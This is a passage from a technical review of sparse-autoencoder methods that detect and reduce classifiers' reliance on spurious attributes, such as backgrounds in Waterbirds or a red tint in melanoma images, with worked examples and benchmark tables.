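With $\alpha = 0$, the cut between target and context is the mean alignment score, 0.92, so the body and the bill are targets and the other four latents are context. The strengths of those four have a mean of 0.035 and a standard deviation of 0.033, which puts the cut for bias concepts at 0.068 and makes water the only one. With $\alpha = 1$, the cut between target and context rises to 1.03 and the bill becomes context too, although it helps to define a waterbird.

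The frequency rule has two weaknesses. First, it compares latents only within a class, not across classes. If sky were equally common behind waterbirds and landbirds, the rule could flag sky for both, although sky would not help a classifier tell them apart. Second, averaging over patches favors attributes that cover much of the image. A lake with an activation of 1 on each of 150 patches has an image-level activation of 0.58, while a sticker with an activation of 3 on each of four patches has 0.05, although a classifier could rely on the sticker just as much.

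### How well single latents detect attributes

Before looking for biases, Choi and Lim used six datasets to test whether single latents detect attributes that people have labelled. For each attribute, they picked the latent that detected it best on labelled training images (100 per class) and set its activation threshold on training data. They then scored the latent on test images by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that have the attribute) and recall (the share of images with the attribute that are flagged).

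For comparison, two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, captioned each image, and a language model judged whether each caption implied the attribute.

| Dataset | Attributes | SAE latent | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
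| RAF-DB | Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Stanford40 | Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The comparison is uneven because labelled examples were used to choose both the latent and its threshold, while the captioning used none. On CelebA, LLaVA-NeXT's captions had higher precision than the latents (0.88 against 0.77) but much lower recall (0.53 against 0.87), and tuning the threshold probably accounts for some of that gap. The result shows that the dictionary usually contains a latent for a given attribute, which someone with labels can find, but not that ConceptScope would find the same latent without labels. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) adopted the same design to compare dictionaries, using 50 labelled training images per category to choose the latents.

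Choi and Lim also checked how accurate the latents' regions are, since necessity and sufficiency depend on covering the right part of the image. On ADE20K, a dataset in which people have outlined objects and scenery, the regions scored 0.399 for area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps. The regions are still rough, so covering the "water" may also cover part of the bird.

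### Finding known biases

The standard test for this task comes from Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*. A method gets a dataset with a built-in spurious correlation and has to find the groups that break it, such as waterbirds on land. It proposes sets of images, each ranked by how confidently the images belong to the set. If $s_1, \dots, s_L$ are the true groups and $T_j$ is the top ten of the $j$th proposed set, then

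$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \max_j \frac{|T_j \cap s_i|}{10}$$

Taking the maximum uses the true labels to pick the best proposal for each group. Someone without those labels would have to look through all the proposals. The score also excludes everything below the top ten.

Earlier methods train a classifier and study its mistakes. DOMINO clusters images by their CLIP embeddings, true classes and predicted classes. FACTS first trains the classifier with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it relies on the easier spurious attribute, and then clusters the images within each class. *ViG-Bias* (2024) improves on this by keeping only the image regions that influenced the classifier. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a language model suggest conditions that might cause errors, and keeps those where errors become more frequent as images match the condition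 more closely.

Without training a classifier, ConceptScope finds the bias concepts of each class in the training set, then ranks test images from the other classes by how strongly they activate the latents for those concepts. If rocks are a bias concept for mammals, the ten bird images that activate the rock latent most strongly should show birds on rocks.

NICO++ is the hardest of the three benchmarks. It consists of real photographs in six classes, and each class appears mostly in one of six contexts during training. The percentage after its name in the table is the strength of this association.

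| Precision@10, in % | ConceptScope | GH-ESD | ViG-Bias | FACTS | DOMINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 |
| CelebA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 |
| NICO++ 75% | 72.9 | 64 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 24.0 |
| NICO++ 90% | 73.1 | 66 | 66.7 | 60.8 | 24.0 |
| NICO++ 95% | 74.0 | 69 | 65.0 | 61.0 | 24.0 |

The GH-ESD column is from Zhang and colleagues, who did not compare their method with ConceptScope. The other columns are from Choi and Lim. Small differences mean little. In their own paper, Yenamandra and colleagues reported 100% for DOMINO on Waterbirds, and 90% for both DOMINO and FACTS on CelebA.

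Waterbirds and CelebA can no longer show which method is better. Waterbirds has only two groups to find, so the score is based on 20 images, and picking test images at random would get about 50%. NICO++ has 30 groups and a chance level of about 17%, so ConceptScope's lead there is more convincing. The SAE probably accounts for some of that lead. Yenamandra and colleagues got only 38% on the 95% version of NICO++ by clustering plain CLIP embeddings, although they used a different procedure.

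ConceptScope's score hardly changes as the association gets stronger, which suggests that something other than finding the skew limits it. The latents may be imperfect detectors of contexts such as "outdoor" or "dim lighting". Another possible problem is the class "waterways", whose spurious context is water. CLIP may well treat water as necessary for that class name, in which case ConceptScope would classify water as a target concept.

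### New biases and a test on 34 models

Choi and Lim then applied ConceptScope to datasets without attribute labels. In ImageNet and SUN397, it found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. For example, mannequins often appear with necklaces, bridegrooms often appear in East Asian settings, ice rinks often appear in New York City, and some dog breeds often appear at dog shows. These biases in the photographs are plausible, but no one checked whether they affect a model, such as whether a classifier does worse on a mannequin without a necklace.

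The closest that Choi and Lim come to such a check is a test on 34 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They split the test images of each class into four subgroups, according to whether the activations of the target concept and the bias concept were above their averages in the class's training images. Accuracy fell in the same order across the models:

1. target high, bias high
2. target high, bias low
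3. target low, bias high
4. target low, bias low

ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes, gave the same order. The drop from the first subgroup to the second would be expected if the classifiers used the bias concept. But images without the usual background may also be harder for other reasons, such as an odd camera angle or a smaller object. Ruling this out would require changing the background while leaving the object alone. The more important result may be that the classifiers do worse when the target is missing than when the usual background is missing, which is reassuring.

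### What the method assumes

ConceptScope uses class labels throughout, to group images by class and to provide the class names it uses as text prompts. It does not need attribute labels or the name of the spurious attribute. Only the evaluation uses attribute labels, to select the latents for the F1 test and to compute Precision@10.

One of the two assumptions behind ConceptScope's conclusions is that an attribute is a problem if it is frequent in a class but not needed for it. Frequency alone doesn't show that a model relies on the attribute, and measuring a model's reliance on a latent takes different tools. The link between frequency and reliance is especially weak for CLIP, which could rely heavily on water even in a dataset where water is rare. But Choi and Lim have a good argument for examining the data directly. A method that looks for mistakes cannot find a bias if the test set has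 no images that break the correlation.

The method also assumes that CLIP's cosines reflect what is necessary for a class. If CLIP associates water with waterbirds, covering the water lowers the cosine and raises water's necessity score. A strong enough association makes water a target concept, which the method can never flag as a bias. In the made-up example, suppose the cosine were 0.23 instead of 0.24 with the water covered, and 0.21 instead of 0.19 with only the water visible. Water's alignment score would rise to 0.96, above the new mean of 0.93, so the method would classify it as a target concept.

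Choi and Lim tested this with albatrosses. They cut the birds out of 100 Waterbirds images and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The average cosine with "albatross" was 0.281 over ocean and 0.252 over forest, so CLIP does favor the ocean. The alignment scores still put both backgrounds well below the bird:

| Images | Seabird latent | Ocean latent | Forest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses over ocean | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
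| Albatrosses over forest | 1.15 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

On the ocean images, the ocean latent scored no higher than the forest latent, even though the images contained no forest. This is good evidence for one species and one pair of backgrounds. Choi and Lim attribute the result to their use of relative changes instead of absolute cosines. That seems only partly right, since the changes come from the same biased similarities. "Albatross" also names a specific, distinctive bird, and the background may have more influence when the name is vaguer, like "waterbird".

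ConceptScope also repeated the sorting with three CLIP models trained on different data. The results agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.875. But all three models learned from captioned web images and could share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that the sorting is right.

### Finding associations through captions

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses words instead of latents. The method examines the model's behavior directly by analyzing search results. It needs no class labels, but it does need a collection of images on one topic, such as jewelry or faces.

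BLIP, a captioning model, describes each image, and a language model extracts short phrases from the captions, such as "smiling" or "black shirt". The program merges phrases with the same meaning. It then ranks the collection by CLIP similarity to a query and compares how often each phrase $e$ occurs in the top $k$ results and in the whole collection:

$$\Delta_{obs}(e) = p_{top\text{-}k}(e) - p_{all}(e)$$

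Parent and colleagues report a phrase if this difference, the over-representation score, is at least five percentage points and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. For the query "person" on FairFace, the model AIMv2 over-represented "Asian woman" by 18.7 points and "smiling" by 12.3. When they repeated the query on a second face dataset, 14 of 15 such differences had the same sign as on FairFace.

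Captions omit details, and captioning models have biases. Parent and colleagues argue that this does not change the direction of the result. Suppose the captions include a phrase for a share $a$ of the images where it applies and a share $b$ of the images where it doesn't. The observed difference is then, on average, $(a - b)$ times the true difference, so it has the right sign whenever $a > b$. If smiling faces make up 50% of the top results and 30% of the collection, with $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.1$, the observed shares are 40% and 28%, a difference of 12 points instead of the true 20.

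The argument requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same in the top results as elsewhere. Suppose that 30% of the images have an attribute in both places, but the captions mention it for 80% of those images in the top results and 50% elsewhere. The method would then report an over-representation of about nine points where none exists. The mention rates could differ in this way because images that CLIP ranks highly may show their subjects more clearly, which makes them easier to describe.

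The formal guarantee is also weak for small samples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the observed difference lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{k} + \tfrac{1}{n}\right)\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}$$

of its expected value, where $n$ is the size of the collection. For 2,000 images, the most that Parent and colleagues used per topic, a top 100 and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to 15 points. Most of the differences they report are smaller, so those depend on the confidence intervals and the repetition on other data.

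Low recall also shrinks the differences. In Choi and Lim's test, BLIP-2 captions identified the background in only 25% of the Waterbirds images that had it. At that recall, with few false mentions, a true difference of 20 points would appear as five points and barely meet the reporting threshold.

The most convincing test of SPELUNKA is artificial. Parent and colleagues turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results were grey, and the method identified "black-and-white" as the most biased phrase. Their test on Waterbirds shows less, because the frequent phrases extracted from the images, such as "water" and "trees", show only that the captions mention backgrounds. They do not link a background to a type of bird.

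The headline average ROC-AUC of 0.93 also needs careful reading. For each query, Parent and colleagues took the 16 phrases with the largest differences, computed each image's CLIP similarity to those phrases, and trained a classifier to predict whether the image was in the top 5% for the query. The classifier's inputs and target come from the same embedding, so 16 phrases related to the query would probably predict its ranking well even if none of them were spurious. Testing 16 arbitrary words would have been a useful control. With only two phrases, the jewelry score was 0.56, compared with 0.61 for the version based on DOMINO's clusters.

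SPELUNKA also leaves people to make a decision that ConceptScope automates. It can report that "smiling" is over-represented among the results for "good", but Parent and colleagues say that it does not assess whether an association is harmful or relevant. *S²COPE* (2026) needed labels for a similar decision. It studied photographs of skin lesions in which colored calibration patches often appear next to benign lesions. A trained concept generator produced phrases such as "green circular patch" without any hint that patches mattered, but choosing which phrases to use for filtering the training data took labels for the images with patches. Adding a patch to a correctly classified image of a malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining on the filtered data and 59.9% of the time afterward.

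## Which latents drive a prediction: attribution in CLIP and the melanoma study

ConceptScope tests whether CLIP needs part of an image by covering that part. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) leave the image unchanged and estimate how much CLIP's score would change if one latent were switched off. This estimate is the latent's attribution. They used attribution to search for latents that CLIP unexpectedly relies on. They also applied it to a skin cancer classifier and found that the classifier treated a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma.

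### Alignment with a text and contribution to a score

Dreyer and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on ImageNet images, with 30,000 latents, of which 64 are active for each image. The SAEs' input is the output vector of the image encoder's last transformer block, which CLIP then normalises and multiplies by a matrix to get the embedding $e$. To compare the decoder direction of latent $j$ with a text embedding, we have to apply the same two steps to it, which gives $q_j$.

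To label a latent, they collected the images that activate it most and averaged the embeddings that a second, smaller CLIP model, MobileCLIP-S2, gives those images. With $\bar e_j$ for that average, the semantic alignment of latent $j$ with a label whose text embedding is $t$ is

$$s_j(t) = \cos(\bar e_j, t) - \cos(\bar e_j, t_{empty})$$

where $t_{empty}$ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The latent gets the label with the highest alignment from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a large version of ImageNet. Naming by nearest text compares words with the decoder direction, while this method compares them with the images. The labels can still be wrong, because MobileCLIP may have learned spurious associations of its own, as Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge.

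A label describes what a latent responds to. Researchers often estimate a latent's effect on the output with the Logit Lens, a technique from work on language models. It assumes that no other latent is active and computes $\cos(q_j, t)$. The result is the same for every image, so it cannot show whether the latent mattered for a particular image.

Attribution does depend on the image. With $y = \cos(e, t)$ for CLIP's score and $z_j$ for the latent's activation, it is

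$$R_j = y - y\big|_{z_j = 0} \approx z_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}$$

The left side requires a new calculation for each latent, but a single gradient computation gives the right side for all of them. Dreyer and colleagues showed that if the constant that CLIP adds during normalisation is small, then

$$z_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = c_j \left[\cos(q_j, t) - y \cos(q_j, e)\right]$$

The factor $c_j$ is proportional to the latent's activation. The first term in the brackets is the Logit Lens score, and the second corrects it for the fact that cosine similarity depends only on the embedding's direction. Strengthening a latent turns the embedding towards $q_j$, which raises the score only if $q_j$ matches the text well enough to make up for the reduced weight of the embedding's other content.

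The made-up landbird over water from the first section shows the difference. Its embedding is $(0.6,\ 0.48,\ 0.64)$, and its cosines with "waterbird" and "landbird" are 0.77 and 0.60. Leaving out the normalisation, the scores are:

| Latent | Activation | Logit Lens, "waterbird" | Attribution, "waterbird" | Logit Lens, "landbird" | Attribution, "landbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird shape | 0.60 | 0 | −0.28 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
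| Waterbird shape | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water background | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 | −0.38 |

The waterbird-shape latent matches the word "waterbird" well but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The water latent has a Logit Lens score of zero for "landbird", yet it lowers the prediction's "landbird" score considerably because it makes up much of the embedding.

The example also shows that the gradient estimate can be rough. Removing the water latent raises the "landbird" cosine by 0.40, close to the estimate of 0.38, but lowers the "waterbird" cosine by 0.77, almost three times the estimate. The error should usually be smaller in a real SAE, where 64 latents share the embedding and removing one changes it less.

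### Deletion and insertion tests

Dreyer and colleagues tested the attributions on CLIP ViT-L/14, using 50 images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and the class name as the prompt. In the deletion test, they set an image's ten highest-ranked latents to zero, one after another, and recorded CLIP's score at each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. In the insertion test, they set all latents to zero and restored them in order of rank, so a good ranking makes the score recover quickly.

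Ranking latents by activation times gradient did well in both tests. Ranking them by activation alone did poorly, and a random order did worst. In the two largest models, the most active latent sometimes contributed nothing to the score or lowered it. Shu and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, also started from the idea that active latents do not contribute equally to the output, and used gradients to find the influential ones.

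The Logit Lens did better than activation alone but worse than the gradient method. Multiplying the Logit Lens score by the activation, which leaves out only the correction term, worked about as well as the gradient method for deletion but often worse for insertion. Dreyer and colleagues think this is because interactions between latents matter more when only a few are active. Integrated Gradients, which here averages gradients over ten steps, was often slightly better when they deleted many latents, but it takes about ten times as much computation.

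They also averaged the attributions over a set of reference images and deleted the same latents from every image of a class. This worked when the reference images came from that class. With 500 random images instead, every method that used the images did much worse, and the Logit Lens, which uses none, did best. So finding the latents that matter for a class requires images of that class, and therefore class labels or at least pseudo-labels.

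These deletion tests are not fully independent of the method, because attribution is defined as an estimate of the effect of deletion. Kumar (2026) argues in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* that deletion tests have made some concept-based explanations look more faithful to the model than they are.

### Two searches for unexpected reliance

Dreyer and colleagues examined the 17,455 of the 30,000 latents for ViT-L/14 that were active on at least 20 images. They measured each latent's clarity, which is how visually similar the images that activate it most are. Most latents had low clarity, but clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly a latent was active on its top 20 images. Attribution also grows with activation, so the latents that influence a prediction most are probably easier to interpret than the average one.

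The first search looks for latents that influence the model's output but match none of the expected labels. A latent qualifies if its attribution is above one threshold and its semantic alignment is below another. In the experiment, Dreyer and colleagues used activation instead of attribution and kept latents whose activation averaged above 3.0 on their top 20 images. This makes the search independent of any prompt, but their deletion tests had shown that a very active latent does not necessarily influence the output.

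They found latents for several properties, including clip art, video game renderings, watermarks, image captions, car logos and pairs of similar objects. Watermarks and captions could well be spurious attributes. But the search tests only whether a property is missing from the list of labels. If the list contains "lakeside", a water latent would match it and count as expected, even in a classifier for birds.

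The second search looks for latents that matter more for a particular image than they normally do for the class. For a class name $t$, Dreyer and colleagues computed the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each latent's attribution over about 200 training images of that class. Then they took images of other classes that CLIP nevertheless matched closely to the same class name, and computed

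$$z\text{-score} = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The search flags a latent if this z-score is above 3 and the latent is active on at least ten of the images. For example, suppose the prompt is "crane", meaning the bird, and a latent for construction machinery has an average attribution of 0.001 on photographs of the bird, with a standard deviation of 0.002. If its attribution on a photograph of a building site is 0.03, the z-score is 14.5.

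Dreyer and colleagues ran this search on CLIP ViT-B/16 and inspected the flagged latents by hand. They counted more than 220 failure cases of four kinds. For each case, they used ROC-AUC to measure how well CLIP separates images of the class from the misleading images, and checked whether a more detailed prompt helps. This prompt used the full ImageNet class name instead of a shortened one and added phrases such as "an image of a".

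| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in ROC-AUC with the better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Word with two meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound noun, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text visible in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlation | 57 | −0.005 |

Better wording helps most with ambiguous words but has no measurable effect on spurious correlations. Most of the failures are misunderstandings of language rather than spurious attributes. The benchmark's spurious cases include 50 that other researchers had already documented in ImageNet. The paper does not make clear whether the 57 include these 50, but if they do, the search itself found only seven.

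A low yield would make sense, because the search is badly suited to common spurious attributes. Suppose that a latent contributes a fixed amount $r$ whenever an attribute is present and nothing otherwise, and that a share $p$ of the class's images have the attribute. Then $\mu_j = pr$ and $\sigma_j = r\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an image of another class with the attribute has a z-score of

$$\frac{r - pr}{r\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

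The z-score is above 3 only if fewer than 10% of the class's images have the attribute. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water, so the water latent would have a z-score of 0.23 on a landbird over water. Real attributions vary more than this, but the search will tend to miss any attribute that usually accompanies the class.

### Why training can increase reliance on a spurious attribute

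Dreyer and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the image embeddings and compared them with text prompts on the same failure cases. The trained classifiers did much better with ambiguous words and visible text. This is unsurprising for words like "crane", since the classifier learns from photographs of the bird and does not use the word. The text prompts did better on spurious correlations.

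This is because a text embedding is the same for every dataset, while a linear classifier learns its weights from the training data. If the background predicts the class in that data, the classifier can lower its loss by giving the background weight.

Suppose the embedding holds two yes-or-no signals, one for the type of bird and one for the background. The bird signal is correct for 85% of the images, and the background signal matches the class for 95%. If the two classes are equally common and the errors are independent within each class, the most accurate linear rule weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being correct. The weights are $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$ for the bird and $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ for the background, so the rule follows the background whenever the two signals disagree. It classifies 95% of all images correctly, but none of the waterbirds on land.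 A text prompt that gave more weight to the bird than to the background would be right for 85% of images, both overall and among waterbirds on land.

Text prompts do not always have this advantage. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP correctly classified only about half of the waterbirds on land. The comparison by Dreyer and colleagues may also favor prompts, because the 50 known spurious cases are specific to ImageNet and only the linear classifiers were trained on ImageNet labels.

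### The melanoma study

Researchers have long suspected that skin cancer classifiers use such shortcuts. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) examined two melanoma classifiers that both had a ROC-AUC of 85%. Saliency maps, which highlight the regions that influence a prediction, suggested that one of them relied on the dark corners of the photographs. These maps are less useful for a feature that covers the whole image, such as a tint, but an SAE can have a latent for it.

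Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, and trained an SAE on images from ISIC, a public collection of lesion photographs. They then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to separate 3,629 images of melanoma from 4,000 of other lesions. Two of the most influential latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background and accounted, on average, for 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output. The red one counted as evidence against melanoma.

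To check that the classifier really used the tint, they doubled the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum, and measured accuracy again:

| | Original images | Red added |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 80.5% | 59.9% |
| Other lesions | 68.1% | 82.8% |

The classifier's miss rate for melanomas roughly doubled, from 19.5% to 40.1%. The same shift in predictions raised its accuracy on other lesions, so the unweighted average of the two accuracies fell by only about three points, from 74.3% to 71.4%.

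To reduce this reliance, Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier on altered embeddings. They took the non-melanoma images and compared those where the red latent's activation was above 2.5 with those where it was below 1.0. The difference between the average embeddings of these two sets is a direction $u$ that represents redness. During training, they moved each embedding $e$ a random distance along it:

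$$e' = e + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which sets the size of the shifts, was 0.5 in the main experiment. The class label stays the same, so a classifier whose output depends strongly on $u$ makes more errors. For a classifier with weights $w$ and a squared-error loss, the shifts add $\alpha^2 (w^\top u)^2 / 12$ to the loss on average, which directly penalizes using redness. The melanoma classifier used a different loss, but the effect should be similar.

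After retraining, adding red lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points (standard error 2.0), down from 20.6 before. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the classifier even less sensitive to red. Both tint latents also lost influence, and the red one now counted as weak evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the redness is in the lesion itself, because some melanomas are red.

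Doubling the red values changes the lesion as well as the background, so we can't tell from the results whether the classifier relies on a spurious tint or on the color of the lesion. A test that recolored only the skin around the lesion would be more convincing. The study also doesn't compare the trained classifier with a text prompt, so it shows that the classifier used red but not that training increased CLIP's reliance on red.

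The latent's activation sorted the images into red and not red, so nobody had to label them for this. The method did need class labels, and a person had to look at the influential latents and decide that a red background should not affect the prediction.

### Testing an attribution by suppressing the latent

In the melanoma study, changing the images confirmed what the attributions had suggested. Changing the latent itself is a quicker check. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, argue in a follow-up, *From Attribution to Action*, that a high attribution alone cannot confirm that a latent causes a prediction. They built a web tool that lets a user pick a latent with a high attribution, multiply its activation by any number from 0 to 2, and see the new prediction. DIAL+, an extension of the removal method DIAL, automates a similar check by looking for predictions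 that flip.

In one example, someone had placed the word "regular" over a photograph of a melanoma, and WhyLesionCLIP misclassified it. The latent with the highest attribution responded to text. Setting that latent to zero restored the correct prediction.

Labarta and colleagues also watched eight machine learning researchers and engineers use the tool on two problems with CLIP. In one, text in the image caused errors. In the other, replacing a man with a woman changed the predicted job to a lower-status one, such as from doctor to nurse. Seven participants identified the first problem and all eight identified the second. All eight corrected the predictions in both, including some who had not identified the problem or the latent responsible. So correcting an error by suppressing latents doesn't show that the person understood its cause. Participants worried that suppressing a latent could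 have side effects and that a correction for one image might not work for others.

### Limiting which latents fine-tuning can add

The melanoma classifier left CLIP's image encoder unchanged. People who want higher accuracy often fine-tune the encoder too, by continuing to train it on their own labelled images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, use an SAE to restrict how fine-tuning changes the embeddings. Their method, SAE-FT, does not require anyone to name an attribute.

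Ordinary fine-tuning changes the embeddings so much that the original SAE no longer fits them. Before fine-tuning on ImageNet, the SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained. Afterwards, its error was 128% of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average embedding. Only 19% of the active latents stayed the same.

SAE-FT trains a TopK SAE on the original model's embeddings and then keeps it fixed. During fine-tuning, each image goes through both the original and the new encoder, which gives the embeddings $e^0$ and $e^{ft}$ and the latents $z^0$ and $z^{ft}$. With $l$ for the number of latents, the method adds two penalties to the classification loss:

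$$L_{resid} = \left\lVert (e^{ft} - e^0) - W_{dec}(z^{ft} - z^0) \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad L_{add} = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{j:\, z_j^0 = 0} \left| z_j^{ft} \right|$$

The first penalty keeps changes to the embedding within what the SAE can describe. The second applies only to latents that were inactive for the same image in the original model, so it doesn't stop already active latents from becoming stronger or weaker. For example, the original model misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, another kind of sailing ship. After SAE-FT, the "pirate ship" latent was stronger than the "schooner" latent, and the prediction was correct.

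Morelli and colleagues tested SAE-FT on ImageNet and four variants of it, including sets of drawings and unusually difficult photographs. They also fine-tuned separate models on iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs) and FMoW (satellite images). An important baseline is a plain L2 penalty, $\lVert e^{ft} - e^0 \rVert_2^2$, which limits changes to the embedding without an SAE.

| | Original CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | L2 penalty | SAE-FT |
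|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 68.3 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Four altered versions, average accuracy | 59.5 | 59.1 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| iWildCam, shifted test set, F1 | 11.0 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| FMoW, shifted test set, worst-group accuracy | 18.7 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Nearly all of SAE-FT's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning comes from keeping the embeddings close to the originals, which the L2 penalty also does. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's additional gain over the L2 penalty marginal. The exception is iWildCam, where SAE-FT scores 3.4 points higher, though its score has a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs.

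The results also depend on the SAE. Average accuracy on the difficult photographs fell from 52.6% to 46.3% when the SAE used 32 active latents per image instead of 16, and from 52.6% to 48.3% when the dictionary had twice as many latents. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalties for these SAEs, so penalties that were too strong or too weak may explain part of the drop.

None of these tests uses a dataset with a labelled spurious attribute, such as Waterbirds or CelebA, and there is reason to doubt that SAE-FT would help much on those datasets. In a photograph of a waterbird on a lake, the water latent is probably active before fine-tuning, so the second penalty would let it grow stronger. Neither penalty restricts the weights of the linear classifier, which trains along with the encoder. The penalties therefore don't cover cases like the red tint in the melanoma study, where WhyLesionCLIP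 already had a latent for the tint and the classifier only had to give it weight.

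## Matching latents to attributes with labels: CLIP layer steering and S&P TopK

In the melanoma study, a person had to look at the influential latents and decide which ones should not matter. If every image has a label for the spurious attribute, a program can instead find the latents by comparing images with and without the attribute. Few datasets have such labels, but methods that use them give an idea of how well methods without them could do.

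### SHIFT: from human judgement to labels

The approach comes from work on language models. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SHIFT and tested it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every example correctly using either gender or profession. They trained a linear classifier on a small language model, Pythia-70M, and found the 67 latents that affected its accuracy most. After reading texts that activated each latent, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated them.

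The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender would score 50%.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
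| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

For the fourth row, Marks and colleagues used labels instead of human judgement to choose the latents, ablating the 55 with the largest effect on gender accuracy in the balanced data. Average accuracy was the same as with the human choice, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. This may be because ranking by gender labels also picks latents that carry information about profession, which a person would have kept. This is a single experiment on a small model, but it suggests that attribute labels don't guarantee a better choice than reading the latents.

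Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT to compare SAEs. In one version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the latents. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession), and it often missed latents that were related to a concept. The other version uses attribute labels to train a second classifier, with weights $p$, that predicts the spurious attribute. It then ranks each latent $j$ by the size of

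$$I_j = (d_j^\top p)\,(\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-})$$

where $\bar z_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar z_j^{\,-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts with and without the attribute. The first factor measures how much the decoder direction moves the classifier's output, and the second how well the latent tells the two kinds of text apart.

The SAE's score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

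$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

Here $A_{base}$ and $A_{abl}$ are the accuracies before and after ablation, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired attribute. With the numbers in the table above, SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$. In the same setting, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with a single TopK SAE, compared with 88% for 16 older L1 SAEs.

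With a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B, the classifier relied mostly on profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treated profession as the spurious attribute and ablated its latents, which raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83% and lowered profession accuracy from 86% to 65%. The procedure can reduce reliance on either attribute, and the experimenter decides which one counts as spurious.

Their second test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, doesn't need a spurious correlation. They train a classifier for each of several classes, ablate the latents for one class, and check whether only that class's classifier gets worse. An untrained SAE with random weights did fairly well on this test when no language model checked the latents. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once. Successfully removing an attribute is therefore weak evidence that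 the latents are interpretable.

Labels can also help people use latents to steer a language model's output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAEs performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on a benchmark where earlier researchers had found that SAEs did poorly.

### A group-aware autoencoder for images

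An earlier attempt on image representations used labels during training, so there was no need to search for the right latents afterwards. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, trained a linear autoencoder that splits a representation $z$ into three parts. The part $z_y$ has to predict the bird, $z_c$ has to predict the background, and $z_n$ holds whatever else the reconstruction $\hat z$ needs. The loss is

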